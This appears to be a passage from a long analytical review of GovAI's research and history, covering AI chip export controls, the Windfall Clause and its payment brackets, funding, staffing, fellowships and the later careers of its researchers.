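There is also evidence that Chinese companies can adapt. In December 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But serving users is a different task from training a model, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for both.

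Many analysts remain skeptical of the controls:

- Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) presents the case that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, likewise argued that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading in this way.
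- American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American companies among the problems.
- *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls with CoCom, the Western system of technology controls during the Cold War. CoCom's restrictions expanded over time, which weakened enforcement, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies.

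Extending controls from chips to remote access looks like the same kind of expansion. But controls that cannot stop China could still delay it, which was part of the original purpose of Cold War controls. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, but nobody can observe how close they would be with unrestricted access to chips.

Leung and colleagues' doubts about controlling software have held up better. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from the three companies' models to improve their own, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Customs controls can do little to stop this. Leung and colleagues correctly identified the easiest part of AI to control, but they underestimated its importance when they called export controls a niche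 tool.

### Standards and international institutions

Peter Cihon, then a researcher at GovAI, looked for a more cooperative approach in a 2019 report on international standards. Two leading standards bodies, ISO and IEEE, were already working on AI, but Cihon worried that they would neglect safety in fundamental research and noted that leading AI labs were not taking part. The donors' reviewer who had praised Dafoe's research agenda objected that standards usually make best practices mandatory, and that researchers had not yet developed the practices needed for the long-term problem.

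Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp then asked whether the world needs a central body for AI. Such a body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but it could also be slow to set up, slow to adapt and a single point of failure. They considered centralization particularly promising for the governance of high-level machine intelligence.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate a share of any extremely large profits. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the promise would still cost little. The donations could support people who lose their jobs to automation, reduce inequality and spread the benefits of AI across borders.

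The proposed payments work like an income tax, with brackets based on a company's profits as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
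| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching this position and would then keep paying the same amount every year. They estimated the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in 2015. At their stated discount rate of 10%, the figure should be closer to $1 billion, so they may have rounded the rate in the text. Either figure is small for a large technology company. They argued that American company law would therefore allow the commitment, since courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect at the time.

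The low starting cost also creates the main problem. A company that made trillions would have an enormous incentive to escape paying. In a 2020 critique included in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, an AI safety researcher, imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid one year's payment. The people drafting the clause might have $10 million, a millionth as much. In Leike's most lopsided real example, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

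Leike said the numbers were made up, and $10 trillion is too high for the brackets above. If world output were $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. This is still around 170,000 times the drafting budget. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers brings diminishing returns, which is probably true, but a company this rich could also lobby governments or move its profits elsewhere.

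O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They thought careful drafting could close some loopholes but admitted that the clause alone probably couldn't stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise. Supporters have since suggested making the company pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces the clause. Critics also worried that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed, which would put the more public-spirited ones at a disadvantage.

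Another common objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax might be better overall, but they argued that the clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it can send money abroad more easily than most taxes can.

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped investors' returns and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In its 2020 report, GovAI said that the clause had inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers. Even if it did, that is a much smaller achievement than getting a company to commit money.

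The lack of signatories matters more now than it did in 2019. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion, which the most profitable technology companies have already reached. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket partly so that companies would test the arrangement with small payments before any real windfall arrived.

Some of the discussion has since moved to public policy. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and capital accounts for the near term, more generous unemployment insurance if job losses reach recession levels, and regular payments to everyone, funded by new kinds of taxes, if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

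## Staff, money and plans, and what came of them

By the end of 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and 1.5 project-manager posts, which Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung shared. A year later it had seven researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators. This was a very small staff for an agenda as broad as Dafoe's, which partly explains the gaps in what GovAI published.

### The money

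GovAI listed three grants in its 2018 report. Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million to FHI as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave $276,000, and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave $250,000 for work with Baobao Zhang.

The £13.3 million was a maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives it as £13,428,434 over three years, with part of it conditional on successful hiring. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) also puts "up to" before the figure, and mentions an up-front commitment of £6 million. GovAI left out the "up to". The donors' reviewer who had praised Dafoe's agenda gave the sum as $13.4 million, using dollars instead of pounds, which understated it by $3–4 million.

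By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last revised its figures, it had committed $12,250,810. At the exchange rates it used for two other Oxford grants ($1.22 and $1.33 to the pound), that is £9–10 million, or roughly 70–75% of the maximum. FHI had about six months left to claim the rest, so it had probably hired more slowly than it hoped.

It is unclear how much of this GovAI received. The award also covered biosecurity and macrostrategy (research on what matters most for humanity's long-run future), and one of its largest parts paid for a training programme. Separately, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 for research led by Dafoe, but GovAI did not itemise this grant. In the 2019 report, GovAI thanked its funders without giving amounts. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what the research in either report cost.

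The Future of Life Institute's grant came with a clearer research plan than either annual report gives. The institute's *Governance of AI Programme* names Dafoe, then at Yale, as the primary investigator. According to the grant's abstract in the institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients*, the project would study four subjects: Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, the prospects for verifying agreements, and features of AI that could affect states' strategies. Ding's reports, Leung's thesis, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's work on attack and defence fit all but verification. The closest work on that subject came in 2020, when OpenAI led a report on making AI developers' claims easier to check. According to GovAI, three of its researchers and six of its affiliates were among the 59 authors.

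### What happened to the plans

The two reports contain six identifiable plans, and GovAI carried out most of them.

| Plan | Report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more researchers | Both | The core team grew from 5 to 7 in 2019 and 9 in 2020 |
| Expand FHI's doctoral scholarships | 2018 | Two scholars joined GovAI in 2019; FHI received more funding in 2020 |
| Expand FHI's Research Scholars Programme | 2018 | It received further funding, including a two-year grant in 2021 |
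| Do more research on China | 2018 | Ding published a chapter in 2019; a reading list and further papers followed |
| Run spring and summer fellowships | 2019 | GovAI reported "another round" in 2020, with 7 fellows |
| Engage with doctoral researchers, particularly in Oxford | 2019 | GovAI reported no result and repeated the plan for 2021 |

The two doctoral scholars were Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for more doctoral positions in February 2020. The Research Scholars Programme gave early-career researchers time to explore questions about humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy added £1,298,023 to hire future scholars, then another $3.1 million in 2021.

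Besides papers, the China work in 2019 included testimony to the US Congress by Ding and Helen Toner about AI in China. Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing passed 6,000 subscribers the same year.

The fellowship is the only plan that GovAI may not have fully carried out. In summer 2019 it accepted five fellows from more than 250 applicants, or about 2%. It planned two cohorts for 2020 but later described a single round with an acceptance rate of around 5%, which implies roughly 140 applications. The pandemic could easily have stopped a spring cohort from coming to Oxford, but GovAI gave no explanation.

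### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left the university in June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Neither report mentioned this plan, which mattered more than the ones they did include. Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe became president. GovAI raised $3.8 million for the coming years. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, became its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and handling its administration. Garfinkel wrote that the move had made hiring and fundraising more flexible.

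GovAI became a separate legal organisation only in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how it separated from its fiscal sponsor, by then Effective Ventures, and set up its own American and British entities. Dafoe left the board that year.

FHI closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), who had worked there for many years, wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he called an epitaph. Citing this history, The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles. Lack of money does not look like the main cause. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI at over $20 million by July 2022, and about 60% of that came from the 2018 award. Had GovAI still been part of FHI in 2024, it would have had to find a new home quickly or close too.

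### Growth since independence

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025. By the end of that year, it was several times as large as it had been in Oxford, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Research team | All full-time staff | Fellows | Fellowship applications | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | Not stated | None | None | Not stated |
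| 2019 | 7 | Not stated | 5 | Over 250 | Not stated |
| 2020 | 9 | Not stated | 7 | About 140 (implied) | Not stated |
| 2024 | 11 | 30 | 36 | 9,700 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 17 | 40 | 81 | 18,000 | $11.9 million |

The 40 staff include people in visiting positions and a large operations team, so the research team of 17 is probably the fairest comparison with the five researchers of 2018. Applications to the fellowship grew far more, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, probably more because of public interest in AI than because of anything GovAI had published.

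GovAI gives two numbers of fellows for 2025. Garfinkel wrote of 74 in his opening letter, but the section on talent development gives 81. Only 81 fits the other figures. It is exactly the 125% increase that GovAI states over the 36 fellows of 2024, and the 100 or so planned for 2026 would be nearly 25% more again. From 74, the increases would be 106% and 35%. Garfinkel may have used an earlier count, but GovAI does not explain the difference.

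The 2025 report also contains something that the first two lacked, a set of aims for each area of work:

- **Risk management:** help AI companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU, and study how to audit them, how to limit harmful manipulation and how to respond to risks from competitors' models.
- **Threat modelling:** publish studies of how people could use AI to attack the electrical grid, commit cybercrime, create computer worms or carry out chemical and explosive attacks, and do more work on biological risks.
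- **US policy:** inform the government's AI Action Plan and analyse workforce policy and American competitiveness.
- **Economics:** develop ways to track AI's effects on jobs, and find out what helps workers cope with disruption.

GovAI also wanted to start work on society's resilience to AI, state and military use of AI, the automation of AI research, and economic growth. It aimed to enlarge the research team by 25–50%, which would bring it to 21 to 26 people, and to open an office in Washington. By late November 2026, GovAI had a Washington office and more than 100 fellows a year.

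### From broad questions to narrower ones

In late 2026 GovAI divided its work into eight areas: threat modelling, risk management, economics, regulation of the most advanced AI, geopolitics, military and government adoption, technical governance, and "frontier research" on how AI may develop and issues that are still speculative. Most of these areas can be traced to the 2018 agenda.

The biggest change is in the questions the researchers study. In 2025, GovAI's Sam Manning and several co-authors measured AI's effect on work directly. They ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal tasks and found productivity gains of 34–140% on most of the tasks.

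Work on catastrophic risk has changed too. In December 2025 Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, considered what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty. These numbers could be badly wrong, but a company or regulator can dispute each one and compare the result with the cost of a safeguard, which would be hard to do with "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

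GovAI no longer treats ideal governance as a separate field, although it still publishes on how to share the wealth AI creates. The narrower questions suit the officials and companies GovAI now advises, who have to make decisions within months.

### Where the authors went

Garfinkel is now GovAI's executive director and Anderljung its director of policy and research. Most of the other main authors left:

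- Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Toby Shevlane also worked there, and later co-founded a company that builds AI forecasting systems.
- Leung left GovAI in 2020. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.
- Miles Brundage, the lead author of the report on malicious uses, was already working at OpenAI by 2019 and stayed until 2024.
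- Ding became a political scientist at George Washington University and joined GovAI's board.
- Of the Windfall Clause's authors, Cullen O'Keefe had moved to OpenAI by 2020, Peter Cihon to the software company GitHub and Carrick Flynn to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

The list is impressive for a group with seven core researchers in 2019. It shows that AI companies and governments wanted people with this background, and that some of them reached positions where they could affect decisions. It is much weaker evidence that their research had influence. O'Keefe's move to OpenAI, for example, did not lead the company to adopt a windfall clause. Able people who took an early interest in AI policy might have got similar jobs without GovAI.

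Anderljung's work for the EU is a more direct case. As a vice-chair, he helped draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal duties for models that pose systemic risks. He had spent years researching rules for such models. However, he took up the role around five years after the 2019 report, so it is better evidence of the influence of GovAI's later work than of anything in the first two lists.

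### How readers judged the work

The editor of a newsletter on technical AI safety recommended the 2019 report and summarised four of its papers in the same issue. The editor found governance papers useful for understanding how technical work might affect the world, but rarely highlighted them because most readers worked on the technical problem. Recommending the report was a convenient way to point readers to many such papers at once.

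The donors' reviewer was more sceptical. They thought governments consult outside experts when making technical policy, so nothing useful would pass until leading machine learning researchers agreed. Pushing for regulation before then could make those researchers hostile to safety work. The reviewer also found that fewer and fewer strategy papers changed their views, and suspected that people interested in the field would produce some of this research anyway.

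The claim about consensus has not held up well. California, New York and the EU have passed laws on advanced AI even though prominent researchers still disagree about how dangerous it is. It is too early to tell whether these laws will do much good.

The reviewer complained that the practices Cihon's standards report would standardise did not yet exist. The more lasting problem behind this complaint is that a policy paper can be right and still give officials nothing to act on. GovAI's current work on audits and safety frameworks is partly an attempt to develop the missing practices.

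The reviewer also doubted that FHI needed donations. FHI had not answered the reviewer's emails on the subject, and seemed to be short of talent rather than money. A year later the reviewer rated its research among the best in the field but still saw no great need for more funding. The reviewer was assessing FHI as a whole, but the assessment fits the hiring condition attached to the 2018 award.

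### The theory of impact

GovAI's staff were asking how the research would make a difference. In 2019 Leung gave a talk in San Francisco called "How Can We See the Impact of AI Strategy Research?" In 2020 Dafoe offered an answer in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact". The essay won a Forum prize and received more votes than any other post that September.

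Dafoe argued that the field should build a diverse portfolio of expertise because the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem is so uncertain. On this view, a paper on export controls can be worthwhile even if no official acts on it, because somebody will understand the subject when a government needs advice. By the same reasoning, the fellowship is as important as the publications. The argument also helps explain why Dafoe had declined to rank the topics in his research agenda.

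The argument is reasonable but hard to test. If any expertise might prove useful, almost any project can count as a success, and a funder has little basis for choosing between them.

The best available evidence concerns the fellows. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In a 2024 survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. But the survey figures are former fellows' own guesses, and GovAI now accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, so many fellows would probably have done well without the fellowship. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, and with 18,000 applications a year GovAI should easily find enough of them.
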